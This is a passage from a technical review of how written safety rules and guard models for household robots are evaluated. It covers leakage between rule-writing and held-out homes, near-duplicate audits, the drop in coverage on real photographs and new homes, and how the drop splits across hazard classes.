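A test can influence plain-language rules through the people and language models that write them, as well as through shared assets. The rules themselves contain no 3D objects, so dividing the asset library doesn't prevent all leakage.

One way that held-out homes can leak into the rules is through a shared list of safety principles. IS-Bench created its hazards from such a list. Its designers started with simulated household tasks, looked for dangers that the principles describe, added objects to create more dangers, and wrote conditions that the robot has to meet. For instance, a designer can stain a plate that the robot will use, based on the principle that food belongs on a clean surface. A rule author who works from the same principle will write a rule against putting food on a stained plate. Because the rule and the hazard come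 from the same principle, they would match in any home where the designer stained a plate.

Holding out homes does not reduce this leak, because the same principles produce the hazards in both sets of homes. Some of Sima and colleagues' rules closely resemble some of the benchmark's 30 principles, so their score would be better evidence about unfamiliar homes if the hazards had come from inspections or accident records.

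An evaluator who has only IS-Bench could hold out principles, giving the author 20 of the 30 and testing on hazards from the other ten. This would be a very hard test for specific rules, because a rule about dirty plates can't be expected to cover a running tap. The test would mostly show whether the author had added rules from general knowledge.

Leakage can also occur when one language model writes both the rules and the hazards, as in Sermanet and colleagues' test, because a danger the model overlooks will be missing from both. AgentSpec's household experiment has a milder version of this weakness, since OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and o1, also an OpenAI model, wrote the rules.

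Work on 3D objects has the same problem. In *RFW-W*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3.7-plus to help label the parts and materials of simulated objects, and then to judge the labels. The model scored agreement on categories at 0.981. Weng and colleagues note that its score for physical properties measures consistency, and that checking accuracy would take independent measurements.

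The evaluator can estimate this effect by having two models each write a rule set and a list of hazards, then scoring each rule set against both lists. The numbers here are invented.

| Author of the rules | Coverage of model A's hazards | Coverage of model B's hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 65% | 75% |

Average coverage is 77.5% when the same model wrote both the rules and the hazards and 62.5% when different models did, so shared authorship raises coverage by about 15 points. Scoring only model A's rules would give a gap of 20 points, but five of those arise because model A's hazards are easier to cover (72.5% on average, against 67.5% for the other model's). The 15-point estimate is still likely to be too low because two models that learned from much of the same text may overlook the same hazards, so people should write a third list of hazards.

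Edited photographs can also leak between the training and test sets. Suppose someone photographs a kitchen counter, then uses an image generator to make one version with a towel beside the hob and another with a metal bowl in the microwave. If the evaluator splits the edited pictures at random, the first version may end up in training and the second in the test. The hazards differ, but the guard model was trained on the same kitchen. It might also have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of the danger. This problem affects guard models that judge images, such as HomeGuard, more than it affects written rules.

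To prevent this, the evaluator can give each original photograph an identifier, attach it to every edited version and keep all versions on the same side of the split. Frames from the same video need the same treatment. Each hazardous picture should also have a harmless version edited in the same place, so that signs of editing don't reveal which pictures are hazardous.

A model may also have been trained on a test home before the evaluation began. *Spatial Arena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models that estimate depth and 3D shape from images. Some of these models had been trained on scenes used in the test. The researchers excluded the affected datasets, including ScanNet++, a collection of indoor scans, from the overall ranking. They could not check commercial models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini for this overlap, because the companies do not disclose their training data.

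Chen and colleagues also recorded 30 new scenes with a handheld scanner. When models estimated depth from a single image, their errors were three to four times higher on these scenes than on the public benchmarks. Difficulty could explain much of the difference, because the new recordings include museum halls and station concourses, which are larger and less controlled than many benchmark scenes. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models had memorised the public scenes.

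Language models that write rules have had many chances to learn about the usual test homes. AI2-THOR was public before RoboTHOR built on it in 2020, and researchers have since published many tasks and hazards set in its rooms. The evaluator can check for memorisation by showing the model half of a hazard description and asking it to finish the text. A nearly exact completion is good evidence that the model has memorised the benchmark, but a failed one doesn't show that the benchmark was absent from its training. Newly recorded homes are safer, at least until the evaluator publishes them and developers train new models on them.

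### Auditing a split

An evaluator can look for shared material before trusting a score:

1. Freeze the rules. List the homes, objects, original photographs and hazard descriptions on each side, and record who or what made each one.
2. Compare identifiers and file contents to find exact copies.
3. Compare shapes, images and hazard descriptions to find near-duplicates.
4. Inspect the most similar pairs by eye.
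5. Remove the duplicates from the test, or group all copies on one side.
6. Score the same rules again and publish both results.

If the evaluator finds the duplicates before anyone writes the rules, grouping them is better because the test keeps all its hazards. Once the rules are written, their author has already seen the other copies, so the evaluator can only remove the duplicates from the test or report them separately.

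The third step usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an object or image, so that similar items get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the usual measure is

`cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)`

A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. The evaluator picks a threshold and inspects every pair above it.

The published audits that best illustrate these steps come from computer vision and simulation. They show how to find leaks and what can go wrong, but not how much a leak changes hazard coverage, because none of them tested a written rule set or a guard model.

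*LocateAnyMesh* (Choy, Yu and Kautz, 2026) shows why comparing identifiers is not enough. Its models take a 3D object and find it in a picture. The training and test objects had different identifiers, and the software checked for overlaps whenever it loaded the data. But when the researchers compared embeddings of the objects and inspected every pair with a similarity above 0.90, they found duplicates in all three simulated test collections.

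The search flagged no pairs in the collections of real images, where the highest similarity was 0.864, but a slightly lower threshold would have flagged at least one pair for inspection. Choy and colleagues describe their duplicate counts as lower bounds. They kept the original test sets for their simulated scores and acknowledge that these scores do not establish performance on fully new objects. They did not score the models again without the duplicates, so it is unknown how much the duplicates raised the scores.

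Weng and colleagues chose their threshold more systematically. Their library has just over a million 3D assets, of which 524,611 are rigid objects. They sampled two rigid objects from each of 1,212 categories and calibrated the threshold on pairs from the same category and from different categories. At a similarity of 0.9782, the search flagged 24 groups of possible near-duplicates for visual inspection, containing 55 of the 2,424 objects, or 2.3%. An audit that uses a different embedding model would need its own threshold, because the model would produce different similarities.

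The share of objects with a near-duplicate is probably much higher in the full library than in the sample. The sample has two objects per category, so each object has only one possible near-duplicate in its own category. The typical category in the full library has 356 objects, so each object has 355 possible near-duplicates. If one in every 100 pairs within a category were near-duplicates, and pairs were independent, 1% of the objects in the sample would have a near-duplicate in their category, compared with 97% in a category of 356. An evaluator who plans to use the full library therefore needs to search all of it for near-duplicates.

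The 24 groups in the sample contain more than 48 objects, so at least one group must have three or more. Since the sample has only two objects per category, that group must include objects with different category labels. If those objects are real near-duplicates, a split by category could put copies on both sides.

Category labels can also be wrong. After inspection, Weng and colleagues moved 147,573 objects, 28% of the rigid objects they kept, to a different existing category. One object labeled as a coupon box was actually a mug. An evaluator who held out mugs before that correction would have left this one among the assets used to write the rules.

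Similar appearance is also an imperfect guide to similar danger. A search that ignores labels could treat a bottle of water and a bottle of bleach as duplicates if they have the same shape. A search for matching shapes would also fail to connect napkins on a warming tray with a tea towel on a hotplate, though one written rule might cover both. For written rules, the evaluator should therefore compare the hazard descriptions as well as the objects. Matching hazards are not always leaks, since a good rule applies to similar dangers, but it is a problem if the evaluator presents them as independent tests.

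### When removing the overlap barely changes the score

Finding an overlap doesn't show that it raised the score. Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2027) measured the effect directly in *BhopalMLS*, a study of models that label laser scans of streets in an Indian city. They used four walking routes for training, two for validation and two for testing. The routes ran close together, so 49.8% of the area visible in the test scans was also visible in the training scans.

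Chauhan and colleagues divided the test into 180 scenes with no overlap and 306 with some, then scored 36 existing sets of results on both parts. If the overlap had helped, the models should have done worse on the 180 new scenes. They scored 0.33 points higher on average there in the test with 12 types of object, and 0.08 points lower in the test with 21 types. The ranking of the models also stayed nearly the same, and the researchers conclude that overlap did not inflate the benchmark.

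Of the 180 scenes without overlap, 162 came from one test route, while most of the overlapping scenes came from the other. The researchers acknowledge that if the first route was easier, that could have hidden a real benefit from overlap. They say the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly for this to happen.

Their detailed results give some reason to think that the effects partly cancelled. In the test with 21 types, the researchers trained ten of the models in full, and nine of those scored lower on the scenes without overlap, with an average fall of 1.7 points across the ten. They trained only the final layer of eight others, and seven of those scored higher, with an average rise of 1.7 points. A modest leak on top of an easier route would produce this pattern, because a model trained in full can memorise more about particular streets. The test with 12 types shows the same pattern,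 but more weakly.

The pattern is not proof, since the two groups of models might simply perform differently on the two routes. Comparing scenes with and without overlap within one route would be a better test. The first route has 162 scenes without overlap and 120 with it, which should be enough.

Removing duplicated assets could also change the mix of hazards in a test of safety rules. If most of the duplicates are stoves, the remaining test has fewer fire hazards, and coverage may change even if the duplicates had no effect. An evaluator should compare familiar and unfamiliar assets within the same hazard class and, where possible, within the same home.

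## How far coverage falls in unfamiliar homes

No published study appears to have scored one fixed set of written rules on comparable hazards in both the homes used to write them and new homes. The two closest studies, EMBGuard and HomeGuard, tested guard models. A guard model can do worse just because a photograph looks unfamiliar, but that doesn't change the wording of a rule, so these studies give only indirect evidence about rule sets.

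Both studies have an advantage over most tests of written rules because the researchers ran the same tests on the original model, before any safety training. If the original model also does worse on the new test, part of the guard model's drop is not due to the scenes in its training set.

### From generated pictures to real photographs

EMBGuard receives an image and a proposed action. It judges whether the action is risky and, if so, names one of seven types of risk and describes the hazard. Choi and colleagues trained it on 15,100 pairs of images and actions, and no training image is a real photograph. They made the pairs in four steps:

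1. People wrote five to ten scenarios for each of 24 patterns of risk, such as heat building up around an appliance with blocked vents. GPT-5.1 then wrote variants.
2. GPT-5.1 turned each hazard into a graph of objects and relations, such as a power strip beneath a plant pot.
3. The researchers changed the graph or the action to get both risky and safe versions. Watering the plant is safe if there is no power strip, and moving the power strip is safe even if the plant is there.
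4. An image generator drew each version, and GPT-5.1 helped to filter out pictures that did not show the intended relations.

One test set has 563 held-out examples from this same process. The other has 329 real photographs, which the researchers took in laboratories and in and around their own homes. Five of the researchers devised these scenes separately, without reusing arrangements from the training set.

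The table compares EMBGuard-4B with Qwen-3-VL-4B, the model it started from.

| Task and model | Generated images | Real photographs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging risk, EMBGuard-4B | 71.2% | 54.3% | 16.9 |
| Judging risk, untrained model | 58.3% | 47.3% | 11.0 |
| Naming the type of risk, EMBGuard-4B | 67.6% | 50.3% | 17.3 |
| Naming the type of risk, untrained model | 53.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
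| Naming the hazard, EMBGuard-4B | 50.1% | 14.6% | 35.5 |
| Naming the hazard, untrained model | 48.6% | 10.5% | 38.1 |

When judging risk, EMBGuard-4B scored 16.9 points lower on real photographs than on generated images. The untrained model scored 11.0 points lower, so about 6 points of the drop are specific to the trained guard model. Training added 12.9 points on generated images and 7.0 on real photographs, so a little over half of the benefit carried over.

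Between generated images and real photographs, EMBGuard-4B's score for naming the hazard fell slightly less than the untrained model's. The smaller EMBGuard-2B lost 29.2 points on the same task, compared with 21.5 for its own starting model. Trained models lost the most ground relative to untrained ones in naming the type of risk. On that task, EMBGuard-4B scored 14.1 points higher than the untrained model on generated images but no higher on real photographs.

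In a separate simulated test, Choi and colleagues measured how failing to name the hazard affects a robot's choice of precaution. They passed the output of guard models to models that plan the robot's actions. The planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the guard model had named both the hazard and the type of risk correctly, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong.

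### Limits of the subtraction

Subtracting one drop from the other assumes that a harder test lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when scores are already very low. The untrained model named only 10.5% of hazards in the photographs, so its score could not fall much further, and the lack of an extra loss there is weak evidence that the skill transfers. The scores for naming hazards and types of risk also count only the risky scenes that each model correctly flagged, so the two models' percentages cover different sets of scenes.

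The two tests also contain different shares of risky scenes. A model that always answered "risky" would score 63.8% on the generated images and 54.4% on the photographs, a fall of 9.4 points with no change in ability. EMBGuard-4B scored 54.3% on the photographs, no better than this model would. A model that caught 90% of risky scenes and correctly labeled 20% of safe ones would fall by about 6.5 points. Two models that differ in how readily they flag a scene would therefore lose different amounts, which could create or hide an extra loss of 6 points. Scoring risky and safe scenes separately would remove this effect.

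The extra loss of 6 points is also imprecise. The published margins on EMBGuard-4B's two scores are ±2.8 and ±1.7 points, so the loss could easily be 3 points or 9.

New objects probably don't explain much of the drop. Choi and colleagues found that about 17% of the objects in the photographs never appeared in the training scenarios, compared with 20% of those in the held-out generated images. The hazards in the two tests were also about equally similar to training hazards. The tests differed more in their actions. In the generated test, 53% of the action templates exactly matched a training template, compared with 30% for the photographs.

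The photographs were no harder for people to judge than the generated images. Four annotators judged risk correctly 85.0% of the time on 60 generated images and 85.6% on 40 photographs. The samples are small, but a 17-point fall would probably have been noticeable.

The most likely explanation is that the models perform worse on real photographs than on generated ones, with some further loss from unfamiliar actions and from scenes that different people arranged. None of this measures how coverage changes from one real home to another. A rule about power strips and water would apply equally to a drawing and a photograph of the same windowsill, as long as the robot recognised the power strip in both.

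### Why a strong correlation can hide a large drop

Choi and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' scores on the two tests, which they take as a sign that their generated images capture the relevant features of real hazards. But a correlation shows only whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, and it would be perfect even if every model lost exactly 17 points. In that case, a developer could use generated images to choose the best guard model but couldn't use them to tell a buyer how often it would be right.

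The ranking is also less stable than the correlation suggests. Across the 18 models in the published results, the correlation between risk-judgment scores on generated images and on photographs is about 0.91. Without one very small model, InternVL3.5-1B, it drops to about 0.60. That model scored 10.9% and 16.2% on a yes-or-no question, far below guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Qwen-3-VL-32B ranked first on the generated images and eighth on the photographs, while Gemini-2.5-Pro went from 13th to first.

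### One guard model on five benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested HomeGuard more widely. Its training pictures are photographs of real rooms to which an image editor has added a hazard, such as a metal bowl in a microwave, or a harmless alternative, such as a ceramic bowl. HomeGuard's own benchmark was made the same way. The benchmark and the training set share no examples, but they could still contain different pictures of the same room.

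The four outside benchmarks cover different settings and tasks. The researchers used only the household scenes from EARBench. MSSBench tests whether a model can tell if a request is safe in the situation shown. SafeAgentBench uses images from a household simulator that was not used to train HomeGuard, and PaSBench includes places outside the home.

Each cell in the table gives the untrained model's rate first and HomeGuard-8B's second. Some benchmarks lack the safe scenes or hazard descriptions needed to compute all the measures.

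| Benchmark | Hazards flagged | Hazards correctly explained | False alarms in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard's own | 67.6% → 91.0% | 33.2% → 74.9% | 32.6% → 13.1% |
| EARBench | 86.1% → 94.7% | 57.3% → 72.1% | – |
| MSSBench | 52.6% → 77.6% | – | 27.1% → 25.0% |
| PaSBench | 69.5% → 83.8% | 37.5% → 53.9% | – |
| SafeAgentBench | 63.5% → 80.8% | – | 43.7% → 30.7% |

The share of hazards that HomeGuard-8B flagged was 13 points lower on MSSBench than on its own benchmark, but 4 points higher on EARBench. The untrained model also did much better on EARBench than on HomeGuard's benchmark, so the EARBench scenes were probably easier to judge. Scores can therefore rise even when the scenes are unfamiliar, and an evaluator who tested only on EARBench might have concluded that coverage had not fallen.

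The benefit of training is more informative. Training added 23.4 points on HomeGuard's own benchmark and an average of 16.3 on the other four, so the benefit shrank by about 7 points. This is close to the 6 points for EMBGuard-4B, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the benefit on individual outside benchmarks ranged from 9 to 25 points. The benefit on EARBench could not have exceeded 14 points, because the untrained model already flagged 86% of the hazards.

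HomeGuard's own benchmark overstates the benefit of training most for explanations. Training raised the share of correctly explained hazards by 41.7 percentage points on that benchmark, but by only 14.9 on EARBench and 16.4 on PaSBench. One reason may be that training rewarded HomeGuard for matching the reference descriptions and for picking the right one of 33 safety principles. The hazards in its own benchmark were based on the same principles, while the outside benchmarks describe hazards in their own ways.

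HomeGuard-8B also raised more false alarms on other benchmarks. It wrongly flagged 13.1% of safe scenes on its own benchmark, 25.0% on MSSBench and 30.7% on SafeAgentBench. On MSSBench, it was barely better than the untrained model. An owner would quickly notice a robot refusing a quarter of its safe chores, and might switch the guard model off.

### Written rules tested again

Lu and colleagues also re-implemented AgentSpec, the language for written safety rules, and ran it on all five benchmarks. It flagged 50.0% of hazards on MSSBench, 61.9% on SafeAgentBench, 66.7% on HomeGuard's own benchmark, 70.3% on PaSBench and 88.5% on EARBench. This looks like direct evidence that the coverage of written rules varies widely between sets of scenes.

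However, the re-implementation runs on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model HomeGuard-8B started from. On every benchmark, it scored within three points of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking alone. The rules improved explanations slightly, by 3 to 7 points, but the range from 50% to 89% mostly reflects how well the underlying model performed on each benchmark.

The 61.9% on SafeAgentBench is 34 points below the 95.56% that Wang and colleagues reported for rules written by OpenAI's o1. This gap doesn't show how far coverage falls in unfamiliar homes, because both figures come from the same benchmark and the homes are the same. The systems also worked from different inputs. Wang and colleagues' rules checked the robot's planned actions and the names of the objects involved, while the re-implementation judged an image and an instruction. It could fail to see that a mug was full of water, which the original could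 read from the plan.

Other researchers have tested AgentSpec on tasks from SafeAgentBench too, with very different results.

| Test | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rules written by o1 | The rules stopped a risky scenario | 95.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, re-implementation | The system flagged a risky image and instruction | 61.9% |
| *RoboSafe*, average over three robot planners | The system refused the task for the right reason | 25.3% |

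*RoboSafe* has the strictest measure, since it doesn't count a refusal for the wrong reason. But it also reports how often the planners carried out a hazardous task, which is closer to the measure on which Wang and colleagues reported 0% for their hand-written rules. With AgentSpec in place, the planners carried out hazardous tasks 66.2% of the time, compared with 84.1% with no safeguard.

The three success rates span 70 points, far more than any loss from unfamiliar scenes in the guard-model studies. Differences in the rules, the planner, the input and the definition of success can evidently affect results more than a new home does. An evaluator who changes any of these along with the home can't tell how much of the lost coverage is due to the home.

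### When the robot has to find the hazard

EMBGuard and HomeGuard received pictures in which the hazard was supposed to be visible. A robot in a new home has to find the hazard first. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guard model could miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. An unfamiliar layout makes that more likely. In the earlier example, the warming tray might be behind a breakfast bar that the robot never goes around.

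*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that explore simulated rooms and report hazards. A model has at most 20 steps, and at each step it can walk, turn, look up or down, or make a report. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, on tasks in eight rooms from two simulated homes, then tested it in four rooms from a third home with a different layout and different individual objects. As with the guard models, this experiment tested a trained model, not a written rule set.

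The trained model found 37.1% of the hazards in the new home, compared with 11.6% before training and 31.2% for GPT-5.5. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false reports, rose from 18.7 to 45.3. A person who did 50 of the 1,000 tasks scored 98.0, so the hazards were visible to someone who looked in the right places.

Yao and colleagues separated the homes carefully, but they give no score for the homes used in training, so readers can't calculate how far coverage fell. The trained model found 37% of the hazards in the new home, which would be a drop of 3 points if it would have found 40% in the training homes, or 43 points if it would have found 80%. The 3,000 hazards in the test also reuse 209 individual placements, such as a pillow on a stove, so they are much less varied than 3,000 distinct hazards would be.

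The study is more useful for showing how much the results depend on exploration. The researchers repeated the test with the model able to look around but not walk, and then with only a single fixed view.

| F1 score | Free movement | No walking | Fixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained small model | 45.3 | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 34.7 | 22.8 | 17.8 |

With free movement, the trained model beat GPT-5.5 by 14.5 points. Without walking, its lead was less than one point. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from walking around to look, and the action records support this. Walking made up 43% of the trained model's actions, while GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning and walked very little.

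Yao and colleagues conclude that current models are weakest at recognising hazards. That may be true of Seed-2.0-Pro, which stayed 6 to 7 points behind the trained model even when neither could walk. For GPT-5.5, poor exploration looks at least as important. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, though, because it was trained on routes through rooms and may do badly when it can't walk. Testing the small model under the same restrictions before training would show how much of its improvement came from recognising hazards and how much from exploring.

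### A missing rule or an unseen hazard

A robot with written rules can miss a hazard because the hazard never comes into view, because the robot doesn't recognise it, or because no rule applies. An evaluator can separate these causes by multiplying three rates:

*hazards caught = share in view × share of those recognised × share of those covered by a rule*

Here is an invented example in which the rules are equally good in both homes.

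| | Familiar home | New home |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that came into view | 95% | 75% |
| Of those, recognised correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Of those, covered by a rule | 80% | 80% |
| Hazards caught | 68% | 48% |

The share of hazards the robot catches is 20 percentage points lower in the new home. The right response is to make the robot look in more places and recognise more of what it sees, not to rewrite its rules to suit that home. If the third rate had fallen instead, better cameras would not help, because the robot would correctly identify napkins on a hot warming tray but have no rule about them.

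In a simulator, the first rate is easy to record because the software can identify which object each pixel belongs to. When Yao and colleagues prepared their training routes, they kept a route only if it brought the robot within a metre of each planned inspection point and the hazardous object filled at least 50 pixels when the robot reported it. An evaluator could apply the same pixel check to test runs. In a real home, somebody would have to watch the robot's video and note which hazards appeared.

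To measure the rules alone, the evaluator describes every hazard correctly, whether or not the robot saw it, and checks whether a rule applies to each one. This is hazard coverage as defined at the start. A second run, using input from the robot's own camera, then shows how much of that coverage remains when the robot must find and recognize the hazards itself.

### A test that would isolate the drop

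Tsai and colleagues want evaluators to test whether protections hold beyond the situations used to develop them. For a written rule set, the test could work like this:

1. Freeze the rules before anyone scores them.
2. List the mechanisms to test, such as something flammable touching something hot.
3. Set up each mechanism once in a rule-writing home and once in a held-out home, using objects that belong in each. The first kitchen might have paper towels against the stove, and the second napkins on the warming tray.
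4. Add a harmless version of every scene, such as the same napkins on a cold, unplugged tray, to count false alarms.
5. Have the same people score both homes from correct descriptions, without knowing which home the author used.
6. Repeat the test from the robot's camera, with the same robot, software and number of steps.

*CAPSafe* is a starting point for the second and third steps. It lists 41 causes of household hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner, and ties each safety condition to object properties. An evaluator can therefore keep the cause the same while changing the objects and the room.

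The test hazards in the rule-writing home should also be new to the author. If the author wrote the rules while looking at those exact hazards, the drop in coverage would combine the effect of a new home with the effect of new hazards. Coverage might fall even in a second test with new hazards in the same kitchen.

Matching also lets the evaluator compare hazards pair by pair. Suppose there are 100 pairs, with these invented results.

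| | Covered in the new home | Missed in the new home |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the familiar home | 70 | 12 |
| Missed in the familiar home | 4 | 14 |

Coverage is 82% in the familiar home and 74% in the new one, a drop of 8 points. The evaluator can read the 12 pairs that the rules covered only in the familiar home to see what changed. If most involve appliances that the rules don't name, the wording is too narrow. The 14 pairs missed in both homes are gaps the rules already had, so they don't count toward the drop.

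A matched test gives both homes the same mix of mechanisms, so it can't measure how coverage changes when a family cooks on charcoal and the author's home had no open fire. The evaluator should therefore also score the hazards that inspectors find in each home, in their natural proportions. If coverage falls by 8 points on the matched hazards and 25 on the natural ones, most of the loss comes from the new home having different hazards, and rewording the existing rules would recover only a small part of it.

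## Which hazard classes fail to transfer

Coverage can drop in held-out homes because the mix of hazards is different, as in the earlier example of fire and contamination, or because the rules cover a smaller share of the same kind of hazard. To measure how much each contributes, the evaluator sorts hazards into classes by mechanism, such as fire or crushing, and scores each class in both sets of homes.

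### Splitting the drop in two

For each class, let *p* be its share of all hazards in the rule-writing homes and *q* its share in the held-out homes. Let *c* be the coverage of that class in the rule-writing homes and *d* its coverage in the held-out homes. Then

`coverage drop = sum of (p − q) × c + sum of q × (c − d)`

The first sum is the part due to a different mix of hazards, and the second is the part due to losses within classes. Here is an invented example with two classes.

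| | Share, rule-writing homes | Coverage, rule-writing homes | Share, held-out homes | Coverage, held-out homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 70% | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Contamination | 30% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| All hazards | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 66% |

Coverage drops by 21.5 points, which the formula divides as follows:

- Mix: (0.7 − 0.4) × 95 + (0.3 − 0.6) × 70 = 28.5 − 21 = 7.5 points
- Losses within classes: 0.4 × (95 − 90) + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 2 + 12 = 14 points

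Contamination accounts for 12 of the 14 points lost within classes, so the rule author should start with the contamination rules. These rules covered only 70% of contamination hazards even in the homes they were written for, so part of the problem was visible before anyone tested a new home. The 28.5 and −21 in the mix calculation mean little separately, because one class's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

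The formula uses the old coverage rates to calculate the effect of the change in mix. Using the new rates instead gives 12 points for mix and 9.5 for losses within classes. The two versions differ because contamination became both more common and less well covered, and that joint effect is counted under mix in one version and under losses within classes in the other. An evaluator can publish both versions or their average, but shouldn't pick one after seeing which looks better.

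The split also depends on how broad the classes are. Suppose the rules cover all stove fires and half of ember fires in any home. If embers start 10% of fires in the rule-writing homes and 20% in the held-out homes, fire coverage falls from 95% to 90%, as in the table. This drop looks like a loss within the class if all fires are in one class, but it is entirely a change in mix if stove and ember fires are separate classes. If the rule-writing homes have no ember fires, the ember class has no value for *c*, and the evaluator has to report it separately.

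No published study appears to give all four sets of numbers for a household rule set. The available studies cover parts of the problem, and some measure only how hard a hazard class is, which is easy to confuse with how badly its rules transfer.

### Rules drawn from one kind of risk

*SAFEMIND* (2025) has the most relevant experiment on written rules. It divides risky tasks into three kinds:

- The instruction is dangerous, such as pouring hot water near a dog.
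- The instruction is ordinary but the scene makes it dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside.
- The robot has several chores that are dangerous in the wrong order, such as turning on the stove before filling the pot.

The researchers made a separate rule collection from each kind:

1. They took 300 tasks of one kind, and a language model turned them into general rules that state a cause and a consequence without naming the original objects. A hairdryer in a bathtub became a rule against using electrical appliances near water, because of the risk of electric shock.
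2. For each new task, the system retrieved the three rules whose text was closest in meaning, and a smaller model discarded any that were irrelevant. The system did the same for each combination of a planned step and something in the scene.
3. GPT-4o planned the task with the remaining rules in view, and a last check compared the robot's actions with them.

A fourth collection of the same size drew equally on all three kinds. The table shows the share of tasks the robot planned without a safety violation, as judged by GPT-4. The top row comes from a separate test of the same planner without any of these safety steps.

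| Source of the rules | Dangerous instructions | Dangerous scenes | Dangerous order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules or safety checks | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% |
| Dangerous instructions | 58.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Dangerous scenes | 41.0% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| Dangerous order | 32.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Equal mix of all three | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.6% |

Differences within a column are evidence about transfer, because the kind of task stays the same and only the rules change. Differences along a row reflect difficulty more than transfer. For example, rules from dangerous instructions scored higher on dangerous scenes than on the kind of task they came from. That doesn't mean they suited the scenes better, because the planner was already twice as safe there without any rules.

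Each of the three single-source collections did best on its own kind of task, but rules from the other kinds still helped a good deal. On dangerous scenes, rules from dangerous instructions raised the safety rate by 35 points over the planner alone, nearly as much as the 38.5 points from rules drawn from dangerous scenes. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. On dangerous instructions, rules from scenes added 22 points, compared with 40 for rules from instructions.

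The mixed collection, with about 100 rules of each kind instead of 300 of one, had the best overall results. It was ahead on two kinds of task and 2.4 points behind on the third. On tasks about order, it beat the collection made entirely from such tasks by 7.2 points. A fixed number of rules would therefore probably work better spread over several kinds of risk.

When the researchers plotted the rules by similarity of meaning, those from dangerous instructions and dangerous scenes largely overlapped, while those about order formed a separate cluster. Most rules in the overlapping group forbid a situation, such as an appliance near water. Order rules instead require one action to come before another. For example, a pressure cooker is safe to open only after its pressure is released, so a list of forbidden objects or places would not help. The researchers argue that order rules depend more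 on context and therefore transfer less well.

The scores only partly support that explanation. Rules about order did transfer worst, but on order tasks, rules from the other two kinds scored only about 5 points below the order collection. That gap might be about ten tasks, because the benchmark has 498 order tasks and as few as 198 would remain after removing the 300 used to write rules. Rules from scenes fell much further short on dangerous instructions, by 17.6 points, even though the scene and instruction rules overlap in the plot. The scores are needed to tell whether one group of rules can stand in for another, because a plot of meanings can show only that they are worded differently.

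In another test, where the instruction stated the safety requirement, the full system met 98.0% of requirements about order, 95.6% of those about forbidden states and 84.0% of those about time limits. The lower scores on unstated order hazards therefore probably come more from failing to find the right rule than from failing to follow it.

All four collections omit time limits because they are hard to generalise. For example, whether a robot must finish cooking rice within a certain number of steps depends on the rice and the heat. Time limits may be the clearest case of rules that don't transfer, but without a collection of them, no score can confirm this.

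These safety rates also overstate how much of the transfer comes from rules that apply to the hazard. In one example, a robot has to put a heavy vase on a table where a cat is lying. It may retrieve a rule about placing heavy objects so that they don't fall, which makes it reconsider the spot without recognising that the vase could hurt the cat. The task counts as safe, but the rule concerns a different mechanism and might not help if the table were perfectly stable.

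Each collection may do better on its own kind partly because of leakage. The researchers generated tasks in rounds, using earlier tasks as examples for later ones, so some test tasks could closely resemble the 300 that the rules came from. The three kinds are also not hazard classes, since a fire can start from a bad instruction, a bad scene or a bad order. The test did not separate familiar from unfamiliar homes, so it can't give values for *c* and *d* for any class.

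### Hazards that models tend to overlook

On the real photographs used to test EMBGuard, Choi and colleagues found that general-purpose models named fire, electrical, slipping and cutting hazards too often. The models under-detected crushing, contamination and chemical exposure, and often mistook them for one of the more obvious classes. A chopping board that held raw chicken an hour ago may look clean, so the contamination is harder to spot than a candle near a curtain.

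A high detection rate for fire can therefore come partly from a model defaulting to "fire" when it is uncertain. A model that does this will catch most fires, but it will also lead the robot to take the wrong precaution when it predicts "fire" for a different hazard. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a guard model classifies a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping hazard, and the planner's response doesn't address the electricity. In the simulated planning test, misclassifying a correctly described hazard lowered the share of suitable precautions from 90.4% to 78.5%.

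The EMBGuard models made more balanced predictions after training, which is encouraging for guard models. But the comparison covers only the photographs, so it gives little evidence about whether a class transfers. The researchers would need to score each class on both generated images and photographs to find out which ones EMBGuard recognises less well in the photographs. The general-purpose models had no safety training on either set, so their results show which hazards are hard for them to recognise.

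The mix of classes in the two tests is known, however.

| Hazard class | Risky generated images | Risky photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 39 (11%) | 28 (16%) |
| Electrical | 57 (16%) | 34 (19%) |
| Slipping, tripping or falling | 33 (9%) | 23 (13%) |
| Cutting | 88 (25%) | 28 (16%) |
| Crushing or pinching | 32 (9%) | 26 (15%) |
| Contamination or infection | 66 (18%) | 21 (12%) |
| Chemical exposure | 44 (12%) | 19 (11%) |

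The three classes that general-purpose models tend to overlook make up 40% of the risky generated images and 37% of the risky photographs. A model that recognised every hazard in the four obvious classes and none in the other three would therefore score about 3 points higher on the photographs than on the generated images. EMBGuard-4B's accuracy at naming the type of risk was 17.3 points lower on the photographs, which a shift towards less obvious hazards can't explain. Most of the fall probably comes from lower accuracy within individual classes, although the accuracy figures leave out risky scenes that the model missed.

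### Missed cues and wrong rules

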